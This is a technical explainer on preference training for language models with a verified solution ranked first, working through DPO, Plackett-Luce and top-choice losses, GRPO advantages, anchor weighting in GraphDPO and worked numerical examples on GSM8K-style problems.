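# Preference training on several responses with a verified solution ranked first

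## Training on several sampled answers and one checked solution

Preference training adjusts a language model's parameters to make better responses more probable relative to worse ones. Each training example contains two or more responses to the same prompt and a judgement about which is better. In early work, people supplied these judgements, for example by choosing which of two summaries they preferred. For mathematics and programming problems, a computer can often check whether an answer is right. One form of preference training therefore samples several answers to a problem from the model, checks them with a program, and ranks a solution that passes above the rest.

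### Sampling and checking

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Several runs on the same problem therefore give different answers. These answers are called candidates, and their number is usually written K. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used 30 candidates for each problem in GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems with about 7,500 training questions. Newer methods tend to use fewer. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which introduced GraphDPO, used eight per problem in its main experiments. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) also used eight when training models to write code with its method, POLPO.

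The automatic check, called the verifier, in its simplest form returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For a mathematics problem, it extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with a stored one. For a programming problem, it runs the candidate program on unit tests, which are small inputs with known correct outputs. Since a program can pass only some of the tests, unit tests can give a finer result than pass or fail.

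Pang and colleagues checked only the final answer and had no measure of whether the reasoning was sound, so a candidate that reached the right number through a faulty argument counted as correct. Below, "correct" means that the response passed the verifier.

Human judgements are hard to train on because people are inconsistent and disagree with one another. For tasks that can be checked automatically, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the field, identifies exploration as the main difficulty, because the space of possible responses is very large and those that earn a reward may be rare. If all K candidates fail a pass-or-fail check, the results give no reason to prefer any of them to another. Adding a checked solution from outside the sample provides a response to rank above them.

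### Where the verified solution comes from

A verified anchor is a response that passes the correctness check and that the training method always ranks first. Many datasets include a worked reference solution for each problem, which the method can add to the list of responses. Otherwise, the method can use one of the model's own candidates that passed the check.

Pang and colleagues paired sampled responses that reached the right answer with ones that did not. They added the human-written GSM8K solution to the correct responses because the model might not produce a correct answer for some problems. Liu and colleagues took their anchors from the reference solutions in GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics) and APPS (programming problems).

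The two origins differ in how probable the anchor is under the model. The model has just written any candidate that passed, so that candidate is probable enough to turn up in K tries. However, getting a correct candidate can take many tries. *Surgical Post-Training* (Lin and Han, 2026) calculates that at a pass rate of 1%, one correct response takes about 100 samples on average, and that sampling yields no training signal on problems beyond the model's ability.

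A reference solution is available however weak the model is, but the model might never have written it. *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) notes that solutions by human experts or stronger models often have low probability under the model being trained. Part of the reason is that people write solutions in a different style from a model that works out its answer as it writes. They usually write up a solution after solving the problem, and *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) observes that the written version often presents conclusions before the steps that support them.

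*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) measured the gap directly for one older model by comparing the perplexity (how improbable a text is under a model) of human text and the model's own output. The model's output had substantially lower perplexity in all four datasets. This suggests a similar gap for worked mathematics, but only by analogy, because the datasets covered other material, including news collections.

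### The score of a response

To compare responses, a training method needs a number for each. The probability of the response is an awkward choice, because it is a product over all tokens and shrinks with length: a 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a total probability of less than one in a billion. Both GraphDPO and POLPO instead use the score from direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The score compares the model in training with a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the same model from before training:

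$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability of the response $y$ under the model in training, and $q(y)$ is its probability under the reference model, both for the same prompt $x$. The positive constant $\beta$ sets the scale of the score. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Pang and colleagues used on GSM8K, a response twice as probable under the model in training as under the reference model scores about 0.07. $\beta$ has no standard value. Liu and colleagues used 0.05 on GSM8K, 0.002 on MATH and 0.5 on APPS.

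The score measures how much the probability of a response has changed from the reference model to the model being trained. If training starts from a copy of the reference model, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the score is 0 for every response. A reference solution that the model would almost never write therefore starts with the same score as a sample that it writes readily.

The formula comes from a reward-maximisation problem. Suppose that each response has a reward $r(y)$, and that the aim is a model with high average reward that stays close to the reference model. The penalty for moving away is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to this problem:

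$$p^*(y) = \frac{q(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best model, $p^*$, takes the reference probabilities, raises those of high-reward responses, and divides by a normalising constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y)}{q(y)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the score. The second involves $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which takes a lot of computation even to estimate. But this term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for all responses to one problem, and a method that only compares those responses can ignore it.

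### From scores to rankings

For two responses, DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, a probability model of paired comparisons from 1952. The probability that A ranks above B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, with the better response in the place of A. Training lowers the loss, and so raises the probability of the ranking in the data.

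Longer lists need the Plackett-Luce model, which Luce (1959) and Plackett (1975) developed. It builds a ranking one pick at a time: first the best item from the whole list, then the best of what remains, and so on, each with probability proportional to its exponentiated score. For three responses, the probability of the order A, B, C is

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}} \times \frac{e^{s_B}}{e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}} \times 1$$

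The final factor is 1 because only C is left. Without C, the product is $e^{s_A}/(e^{s_A}+e^{s_B})$, which is the Bradley-Terry probability. So the Plackett-Luce model with K = 2 is the Bradley-Terry model, and DPO is the two-response case of a loss on rankings.

The two models also agree when C stays on the list. If the exponentiated scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 1, the three orders with A above B have probabilities of 1/4 (A, B, C), 1/4 (A, C, B) and 1/6 (C, A, B). These add up to 2/3, the same probability Bradley-Terry gives for A above B when only those two are compared. Yamashita and colleagues rely on this property when a verifier settles some comparisons in a list and leaves others open.

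The normalising constant drops out in the same way for any K. Put the full reward in place of the score, and every exponent gains the same amount, $c = \beta \log Z(x)$. For the first pick this gives

$$\frac{e^{s_A+c}}{e^{s_A+c}+e^{s_B+c}+e^{s_C+c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{s_A}}{e^{c}\,(e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+e^{s_C})} = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}}$$

and the second pick works out likewise. Nothing in the argument depends on what $c$ is. Any constant added to all the scores in a list leaves every ranking probability as it was, and only the differences between scores matter. Liu and colleagues make practical use of this: they subtract the list's average score from each score to keep the computation numerically stable, and the loss does not change.

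### The push on each answer

The effect of a ranking loss on one particular response is its score coefficient: the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to that response's score. A positive coefficient pushes the score up and a negative one pushes it down. For two responses with A ranked above B, the log-likelihood is $s_A - \log(e^{s_A}+e^{s_B})$, and the coefficients are

$$a_A = 1 - P(A \succ B), \qquad a_B = -\bigl(1 - P(A \succ B)\bigr)$$

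The coefficients are +0.5 and −0.5 when the scores are equal. They shrink to +0.1 and −0.1 once the model gives the right order a probability of 0.9, so a comparison that the model already gets right has little further effect. The training step multiplies each coefficient by $\beta$ and the gradient of its response's log-probability, then sums the products over the list.

The two coefficients sum to zero, as do the coefficients for a list of any length. Raising every score by the same small amount doesn't change the ranking probability, so the derivative in that direction, which is the sum of the coefficients, is zero. Yamashita and colleagues also prove this by counting. Each pick adds 1 to the coefficient of the response picked. It also lowers the coefficient of every response available at that pick by that response's probability of being picked. Those probabilities sum to 1, so each pick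 adds nothing to the total.

The coefficients with which a ranking loss pushes the responses' scores up or down therefore sum to zero. If the anchor's coefficient is +0.6, the other coefficients must add up to −0.6, and the choice of loss determines how that total is split among them. One wrong answer may receive nearly all of it, and some of the other responses may even have positive coefficients.

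The pushes on the responses sum to zero, but this does not guarantee that the correct response becomes more probable. All the responses share the same parameters, so a push on one moves the others too. The loss also depends only on the differences between scores, so it falls even when both scores drop, provided the wrong answer's score drops further. When Pang and colleagues trained with the plain DPO loss on GSM8K, the log-probability of the correct responses fell over training even as the gap between correct and wrong ones widened. They added a separate term that directly raises the probability of the correct response. After one round of training, accuracy on the test questions was 73.1% with the term and 61.8% without it. This term is not part of the ranking model, so the zero-sum rule does not apply to it.

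### Four answers to one problem

A small example shows how the losses differ. One GSM8K question asks how many clips a girl sold in total if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The right answer is 72. Suppose the list for this question holds four invented answers, A, B, C and D, and A is the verified anchor. The formulas are the same whether A came from the dataset or from the model. C and D are always wrong, and B has two versions.

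| Answer | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| A (anchor) | 48 + 24 = 72, correct | 48 + 24 = 72, correct |
| B | 48 + 96 = 144, wrong | 1.5 × 48 = 72, correct |
| C | 24, wrong (May only) | 24, wrong (May only) |
| D | 48 + 48 = 96, wrong | 48 + 48 = 96, wrong |

In case one, the verifier returns 1 for A and 0 for the other three responses. In case two, it returns 1 for both A and B, so they tie.

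Four answers form six pairs and can be ranked in 24 orders, six of which put A first. Should the model be trained only on comparisons between A and each other answer, or also on those among B, C and D? If the latter, how should B, C and D be ranked, given that all three failed in case one? In case two, how should a method treat B, which is as correct as A and ranks below it only because A is the anchor?

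## Comparing the verified solution with every other answer

In case one, the verifier's results support ranking A above B, C and D, but they give no reason to prefer one wrong answer to another. A loss can treat the list as a single choice in which A should come first, or it can compare A with each wrong answer separately and add up the results.

### One choice from the whole list

Six of the 24 possible orders put A first. The Plackett-Luce model gives one of them the probability

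$$P(A \succ B \succ C \succ D) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}+e^{s_D}} \times \frac{e^{s_B}}{e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}+e^{s_D}} \times \frac{e^{s_C}}{e^{s_C}+e^{s_D}}$$

The other five have the same first factor. The remaining factors are the Plackett-Luce probability of one particular order of B, C and D. Over all six orders of those three answers, these probabilities add up to 1. The total probability of the orders that begin with A is therefore just the first factor:

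$$p_A = \frac{e^{s_A}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The sum runs over the whole list, including A. The top-choice loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$L_{\text{top}} = -\log p_A = -s_A + \log \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) derived this loss by the same summation in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* and called it Softmax-DPO. It is also the standard loss for training a classifier, with the answers on the list as the classes and A as the correct class. With only one wrong answer on the list, it becomes the DPO loss.

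The wrong answers must stay in the sum even though none can be ranked first. Yamashita and colleagues point out that if the model could pick only from the answers allowed in first place, it would pick A with probability 1, and there would be nothing for the loss to correct.

Write $p_j$ for the probability that the model picks answer $j$ first. The derivatives of $\log p_A$ give the score coefficients:

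$$a_A = 1 - p_A, \qquad a_j = -p_j \ \text{ for each wrong answer}$$

The upward push on the anchor equals the probability that some wrong answer comes first, and the downward push on each wrong answer equals the probability that it comes first. As $p_A$ approaches 1, all the pushes shrink to zero.

### Separate comparisons

The pairwise decomposition applies the DPO loss to A and each wrong answer in turn:

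$$L_{\text{pair}} = \sum_{j \neq A} -\log \sigma(s_A - s_j)$$

This loss adds the negative log probabilities of the comparisons, which is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities as if the comparisons were independent. Under the Plackett-Luce model they are dependent, because the verified solution, A, takes part in all of them.

If three answers A, B and C have equal scores, A ranks above B with probability 1/2 and above C with probability 1/2, and the product is 1/4. But the probability that A ranks above both is 1/3, because each answer is equally likely to come first. The product is lower because it ignores that A is more likely to be near the top in a ranking that puts it above B. Three equally likely orders put A above B: ABC, ACB and CAB. A is also above C in two of them, so A ranks above C with probability 2/3 given that it ranks above B, and the probability of both is 1/2 × 2/3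 = 1/3.

The pairwise loss is never smaller than the top-choice loss. To prove this, let $u_j = e^{s_j - s_A}$ for each wrong answer, a positive number. The two losses become

$$L_{\text{top}} = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_j u_j\Bigr), \qquad L_{\text{pair}} = \log \prod_j (1 + u_j)$$

where $j$ now runs over the wrong answers only. Multiplying out the product gives 1, plus each $u_j$, plus products of two or more of the $u_j$. These extra terms are all positive, so $L_{\text{pair}} \geq L_{\text{top}}$. The losses are equal only when there is a single wrong answer. For four answers with equal scores, the top-choice loss is log 4, or about 1.39, and the pairwise loss is log 8, or about 2.08.

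With K − 1 wrong answers, the pairwise loss is also at most K − 1 times the top-choice loss, because no single pair's loss, $\log(1 + u_j)$, can exceed the top-choice loss. Both losses therefore approach zero together as A's score rises far above all the others. They have the same ideal outcome but produce different gradients before the model reaches it.

### The pushes in case one

In the pairwise loss, each wrong answer has a coefficient of $-\sigma(s_j - s_A)$, and A's coefficient is the negative of their sum. The table gives the coefficients of both losses for three sets of scores.

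| Scores of A, B, C, D | Loss | A | B | C and D, each | B's push divided by C's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Top choice | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Summed pairs | +1.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 0, 0 | Top choice | +0.39 | −0.22 | −0.08 | 2.7 |
| 2, 1, 0, 0 | Summed pairs | +0.51 | −0.27 | −0.12 | 2.3 |
| −3, 1, 0, 0 | Top choice | +0.99 | −0.57 | −0.21 | 2.7 |
| −3, 1, 0, 0 | Summed pairs | +2.89 | −0.98 | −0.95 | 1.03 |

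When the scores are equal, the summed pairwise loss pushes every answer exactly twice as hard as the top-choice loss does. When the scores differ, the two losses distribute their push differently. If A leads with a score of 2 and B is next at 1, both losses push B down hardest, but the top-choice loss puts a slightly larger share of its downward push on B.

The two losses differ much more when the anchor, A, scores below the other answers. In the last two rows, A is far below all three, so each pairwise coefficient is close to its limit of −1 and the pairwise loss pushes B down barely more than C. The top-choice loss still pushes B down 2.7 times as hard as C, because this ratio is always $e^{s_B - s_C}$, whatever A's score.

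The anchor's gradient coefficient never exceeds 1 under the top-choice loss, but it can approach K − 1 when the pairwise losses are summed. A problem with seven wrong answers may then count several times as much in training as a problem with one. Dividing the sum by the number of pairs fixes this, but it doesn't change how the gradient is split among the wrong answers.

### Why the highest-scoring wrong answer gets the largest push

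Neither loss compares B with C, so swapping their scores would leave both losses unchanged. The top-choice loss still pushes B's score down more than C's, because B accounts for more of the probability that a wrong answer comes first.

Chen and colleagues write the coefficient of a wrong answer as the product of two weights. The first is $1 - p_A$, which measures how far the model is from picking the right answer. The second is that wrong answer's share of the total exponentiated score of all the wrong answers. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the weights for B are 0.39 and 0.58, and their product is 0.22. Chen and colleagues call answers with a large second weight hard negatives, and they attribute the method's advantage over DPO partly to its focus on them.

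This weighting tends to make the wrong answers' scores converge. It pushes B's score down faster than C's until the two are equal. For a fixed average score among the wrong answers, both losses are lowest when all the wrong answers score the same. A full-ranking loss, by contrast, trains the model to put them in a particular order.

How "hard" a wrong answer is here depends only on how much its probability has changed since the reference model. If the model writes B a thousand times as often as C, and training has changed neither probability, both get the same coefficient. On the first step of training from a copy of the reference model, every wrong answer gets −1/K. Chen and colleagues describe hard negatives as the items the model is more likely to output. That holds if the reference model gives all the items roughly the same probability, as they assume when they interpret the score as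 an absolute preference.

The constant $\beta$ controls how strong the effect is. Since $e^{s} = (p/q)^{\beta}$, a wrong answer that has become 100 times as probable gets the following push relative to one that has not changed:

| $\beta$ | Relative push |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 1.3 |
| 0.002 | 1.01 |

Chen and colleagues used $\beta = 1$, and the table also includes Liu and colleagues' three values for GraphDPO, which are 0.5, 0.05 and 0.002. The probability of a long answer can change by much more than a factor of 100. If each of 200 tokens becomes 5% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times as probable, but with $\beta = 0.05$ the push on it is only 1.6 times the push on an unchanged answer. At the small values of $\beta$ common in mathematics, the top-choice loss treats wrong answers more evenly than the term "hard negative" suggests.

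### How GRPO weights the same answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method from 2024, also samples several answers to one problem and weights each relative to the others. It gives every answer a reward $r_i$ and computes a number called the advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\text{std}(r)$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

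If all four answers in case one are samples from the model, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average of 0.25 gives +0.75 for A and −0.25 for each wrong answer, the same as the top-choice coefficients at equal scores. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives +1.73 and −0.58. So the two methods weight the answers in the same proportions on the first step from a copy of the reference model.

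After that, the top-choice coefficients change with the scores and shrink as A's score rises above the others, but GRPO's advantages depend only on the rewards, so each wrong answer in the group still gets −0.58. In GRPO, the updates weaken as new samples are drawn. More of them pass as the model improves, and a group in which all pass has advantages of zero. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes more weight. With one correct answer in eight, A's advantage is 2.65, whereas its top-choice coefficient can't exceed 1.

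Yamashita and colleagues say that the updates of GRPO and likelihoods of this kind are connected but their objectives are not equivalent, and they list further differences. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens, while the DPO score sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens. GRPO also clips its updates, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far from its value at sampling time. In one of their program-synthesis experiments, they tested a variant of POLPO that ranked fully correct programs above the rest and left the others unordered. It performed much like GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, as long as the search space was small enough for correct programs to turn up.

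*Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) identifies GRPO's equal treatment of wrong answers as a weakness. The paper tracks the logarithm of $p/q$ for each answer, which is the score without the factor $\beta$. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, was trained with GRPO on about 17,000 problems, a substantial fraction of the wrong answers became much more probable than under the reference model. GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the reference model holds these answers back, but it also holds back correct answers that have become more probable.

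The top-choice loss would push these wrong answers down more than any others in their groups. This is a reason to use it, but it might not have prevented the problem. The answers gained probability even though GRPO was pushing them down, presumably because other updates to the shared parameters raised them. With a small $\beta$, the additional push might be too weak to reverse that increase.

### Results with several wrong answers

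Chen and colleagues tested the top-choice loss on recommendation. The prompt lists what a user has watched, read or listened to and a set of candidate items, and the model must name the item the user chose next. During training, the chosen item was the preferred response and the other responses were randomly drawn items. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the model named the right item after training with one wrong item, three wrong items in separate DPO pairs, or three wrong items in one top-choice loss.

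| Training | LastFM (music) | MovieLens (films) | Goodreads (books) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one wrong item | 63.4 | 49.5 | 63.8 |
| DPO, three separate pairs | 64.1 | 49.5 | 66.3 |
| Top choice, three wrong items | 64.8 | 52.6 | 66.6 |

Top choice did best on all three datasets, but on two of them it led separate pairs by well under one percentage point. On Goodreads, most of the gain came from training on more wrong items, with either loss. The larger lead on MovieLens is weak evidence because it seems to come from only three test cases. All of the MovieLens figures are multiples of 1/95, which suggests 95 cases in total. The model trained on separate pairs also failed to name a valid item in about 5% of cases, compared with 1% for top choice.

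In a separate test on LastFM, Chen and colleagues varied the number of wrong items from 1 to 15, and accuracy kept improving as the number grew. The preferred item's score also rose further and more steadily under the top-choice loss than under DPO. This matters because Pang and colleagues had seen correct answers become less probable under plain DPO. However, item titles are short, and the same may not hold for a worked solution of several hundred tokens.

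Chen and colleagues also count reduced computation as an advantage. The model must process six responses for three separate pairs but only four for a top-choice list, because the preferred response appears once in the list. This saving comes from how the program arranges the data, since a program that scores each response once can compute either loss from the same four scores.

Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *STAIF*, used the top-choice loss to train models to follow instructions with many constraints. They separated soft constraints, such as an encouraging tone, from hard ones that a program can check, such as valid JSON. The first stage of training used the top-choice loss for the soft constraints, and the second used GRPO with the fraction of hard constraints satisfied as the reward.

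Each list in the first stage held one response that satisfied the full instruction and three that did not. Hong and colleagues produced those three by having a language model respond to altered versions of the instruction. One version dropped half of the soft constraints, another dropped all of them, and the third reversed their meaning. Programs checked the preferred responses against the hard constraints, while the soft constraints were checked by model judgements with human review, so the verification was partly a matter of opinion.

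Hong and colleagues then compared training on these lists with training on only one wrong response. The figures below are the percentages of prompts on which a model satisfied every constraint under strict checking in two instruction-following tests.

| Model and training | IFEval, one wrong response | IFEval, several | IFBench, one wrong response | IFBench, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, first stage only | 76.3 | 79.4 | 34.0 | 38.4 |
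| Qwen2.5-7B, both stages | 85.0 | 87.0 | 42.2 | 44.2 |
| Tulu3-8B, first stage only | 76.5 | 80.1 | 31.6 | 35.0 |
| Tulu3-8B, both stages | 87.5 | 90.4 | 48.3 | 50.3 |

Using several wrong responses helped in every row, by about two to four points. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Hong and colleagues did not tune the number of wrong responses. They also did not train on the same three wrong responses as separate pairs, so their results don't show whether the loss itself caused the improvement. Chen and colleagues did compare their loss with training on separate pairs, and their results suggest that most of the benefit may come from the additional responses.

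Neither experiment used a model's own failed attempts at a mathematics problem. The experimenters controlled how the random films and the responses to altered instructions differed from the preferred response. A model's wrong answers to one problem can range from a single mistake to nonsense, so the choice of which ones to include in the list matters more.

### Plausible and obvious mistakes

Two papers from 2026 tested whether some wrong answers are more useful for training than others. Both used ordinary DPO with one wrong answer per pair, so their results are relevant to which wrong answers to include, and only indirectly to how the top-choice loss divides its gradient among them.

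Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, looked for wrong solutions that are nearly right. In their example, John buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The wrong solution calculates the discounted total of $10.80, but subtracts the undiscounted $12 from $20 in the last step. They built a checker to find such solutions automatically. It compares each solution with a reference step by step and looks for missing steps, contradictions, faulty algebra and a wrong final answer. It selected roughly 10,000 pairs from about 600,000 solutions written by a larger model.

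They trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters on these pairs, and also on random pairs chosen by the final answer alone. On GSM8K, accuracy was 1.6 to 3.0 points higher with the selected pairs than with the random ones. On MATH, the advantage was 2.4 to 3.0 points, and the random pairs left all three models slightly worse than before training. These differences are several times the variation between repeated runs, so they are fairly good evidence that the choice of pairs matters.

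It is weaker evidence about near misses because Lu and colleagues changed more than one thing. Their checker also judged the preferred solutions, whereas a preferred solution in a random pair might have reached the right number by bad reasoning. They also gave the selected pairs different weights in the loss, with higher weights for wrong solutions to which the model assigned low probability. The top-choice loss puts more weight on wrong solutions that have become more probable.

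Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a separate model to generate plausible mistakes. They used GRPO with a reversed reward that favoured well-formatted solutions with convincing reasoning and a wrong final answer. They then used DPO to further train three models that had already been trained with GRPO, pairing each model's own correct answers with either these plausible mistakes or ordinary sampled ones. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores because the paper's averages are the sum of the seven scores divided by eight.

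| Model | GRPO only | Then DPO with ordinary mistakes | Then DPO with plausible mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Training with plausible mistakes gave better results than training with ordinary ones for all three models. But the gain over stopping after GRPO was only 0.3 to 0.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.03% average improvement reported in the abstract. More clearly, DPO on ordinary mistakes made already trained models worse.

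Di and colleagues attribute this to how closely the plausible mistakes resemble correct solutions. A reward model (a model trained to grade responses) scored them almost as highly as correct answers, and it gave most ordinary mistakes negative scores. But high scores were to be expected, because the same reward model had supplied part of the reward for generating the plausible mistakes. The plausible mistakes also relied more often on a false fact or theorem, while the ordinary ones more often involved faulty logic. Either the resemblance to correct solutions or the type of error could have contributed to the result.

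Training on rejected answers that resemble correct ones is risky because some of them may be correct. In a further test, Di and colleagues removed the requirement that the generated rejected answers be wrong. DPO on these pairs lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.3 to 27.0, whereas with the requirement in place the average rose to 34.5. The top-choice loss carries a similar risk when a verifier fails a correct answer, for example because it cannot read the answer's format. If that answer has become more probable during training than the true mistakes on the list, the loss pushes its probability down the most.

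## How adding a verified solution changes which comparisons exist

The top-choice loss and the pairwise loss both need at least one correct and one wrong answer to the same problem, so how much a reference solution adds depends on how many of the model's own candidates are correct.

### Counting comparisons

Suppose a pass-or-fail verifier finds *c* correct and *w* wrong answers among the K candidates. Comparing each correct answer with each wrong one gives *c* × *w* comparisons. Adding a reference solution raises this to (*c* + 1) × *w*. If the top-ranked solution instead comes from the candidates that passed, the number stays at *c* × *w* because it is already counted.

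If A is the verified solution from the dataset, the model's own candidates are B, C and D. When all three are wrong, they allow no comparisons between a correct response and a wrong one, and adding A creates three. When only B is correct, adding A raises the number of these comparisons from two to four.

Below, a silent prompt is one whose responses allow no comparison. If each candidate is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that a prompt is silent is

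$$p^K + (1-p)^K \ \text{ without the anchor}, \qquad p^K \ \text{ with it}$$

The anchor removes the second term, which is the probability that every candidate is wrong.

| *p* | K = 2, no anchor | K = 2, anchor | K = 8, no anchor | K = 8, anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 1% | 43% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 81% | 43% | 43% |

On hard problems, with *p* = 0.1, adding the verified solution makes almost every prompt usable. On easy ones, with *p* = 0.9, it makes almost no difference, because nearly all the prompts that provide no comparison are ones where every candidate is correct, and adding another correct answer still leaves no wrong answer to compare it with.

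The anchor also adds comparisons to prompts that already had some. On average, K candidates give K(K − 1)*p*(1 − *p*) comparisons, and the anchor adds K(1 − *p*), a relative increase of 1/((K − 1)*p*). With *p* = 0.5, the anchor triples the number of comparisons at K = 2 but adds only 29% at K = 8.

### When problems differ in difficulty

These formulas use one value of *p* for every problem. In practice, a model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never, which makes silent prompts more common than the formulas predict. If half the problems have *p* = 0 and half have *p* = 0.2, the average is still 0.1, but 58% of prompts are silent at K = 8 instead of 43%. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that variation in *p* never makes the share of silent prompts smaller than the formula gives for the average *p*.

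Silent groups were also counted while training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO and four samples per problem. Of 800 groups logged in one run, 55% were all wrong and 14.5% were all correct, so 69.5% were silent. The formula gives only 32% for *p* = 0.25, roughly the model's accuracy before training. Adding reference solutions would have given the all-wrong groups a correct answer and left only the 14.5% silent.

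Silent groups appear to have lowered accuracy in that experiment. Test accuracy after training was 28.4% with four samples per problem and 81.7% with eight, but Nie and colleagues also changed other settings between these runs. Lack of ability may not explain most of the failures, either. The untrained model scored 25.5% on the main test, but 81.4% on 200 of the questions when it could write up to 512 tokens. The four-sample training runs allowed 256, so many answers marked wrong may have been unfinished.

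To estimate how many prompts are all wrong when difficulty varies, one needs a distribution of failure rates. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) uses the Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. One member of this family, with many problems near each extreme, gives a simple formula. If the average failure rate is *m*, the expected share of all-wrong prompts is

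$$\prod_{i=0}^{K-1} \frac{m+i}{1+i}$$

For *m* = 0.9 and K = 8, this is 76%, compared with 43% when every problem has the same failure rate. More sampling also helps less than the simple formula suggests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that if enough problems have success rates close to zero, the share still unsolved after K attempts falls only as a power of K, even though the probability of failing every attempt at a single problem falls exponentially.

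### GraphDPO's anchor term

GraphDPO samples K candidates from the current model, groups them by verifier result, and compares only responses from different groups. To add an anchor, it appends the reference solution to the list as one more response, above every candidate that is strictly worse. The anchor's own loss is

$$\ell_A = -s_A + \log\Bigl(e^{s_A} + \sum_{j \in W} e^{s_j}\Bigr)$$

where *W* is the set of strictly worse candidates. This is the top-choice loss with the other correct answers left out. In case one, nothing is left out and the two losses are identical. In case two, with equal scores, the anchor term gives A a coefficient of +2/3 and C and D −1/3 each. B gets zero, whereas a top-choice loss over the whole list would push it down.

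Each correct candidate has its own loss, computed against the wrong answers. Liu and colleagues combine these losses with the anchor's using a weight λ, which falls linearly from 2.5 to 1 during training on GSM8K. They reason that the reference solution is more useful early on, when few candidates are correct, and that the model's own correct answers provide enough positive examples later.

Liu and colleagues recommend a starting weight between K/4 and K/3 for the anchor's loss, or 2 to 2.67 for K = 8. They argue that the anchor needs a larger weight to make its gradient similar in size to the candidates' gradient, because the anchor contributes one loss while the candidates contribute several. They expect the required weight to grow with K.

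This argument supports a weight above 1, but not the specific range of K/4 to K/3. With a pass-or-fail verifier, the number of candidate losses equals the number of correct candidates. That number would be between K/4 and K/3 if the model solved a quarter to a third of its attempts, but the untrained model's accuracy on GSM8K was 81%, or about 6.5 correct answers in eight. At K = 2, the range gives a starting weight of 0.5 to 0.67, which would have to rise to reach 1.

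Liu and colleagues also tried different starting weights on GSM8K and found the best results between 2 and 2.5, where they varied by less than 0.2%. Adding the anchor changed accuracy by only 0.33 points at K = 8, so this test could hardly have shown a large difference between weights.

### The equation and the code

The paper's equation for the total loss and its published code treat the weight differently. Leave aside the separate penalty for moving away from the reference model, and let $\ell_i$ be the loss of correct candidate *i*. With a pass-or-fail verifier and at least one correct and one wrong candidate, the two versions are

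$$L_{\text{equation}} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \ell_i + \lambda\,\ell_A, \qquad L_{\text{code}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{c} \ell_i + \lambda\,\ell_A}{c + \lambda}$$

The equation averages the candidates' losses and then adds the weighted anchor loss, while the code takes one weighted average of all the losses, including the anchor's. Liu and colleagues state that they used the code's loss in all their experiments, so their results are evidence about the code's version.

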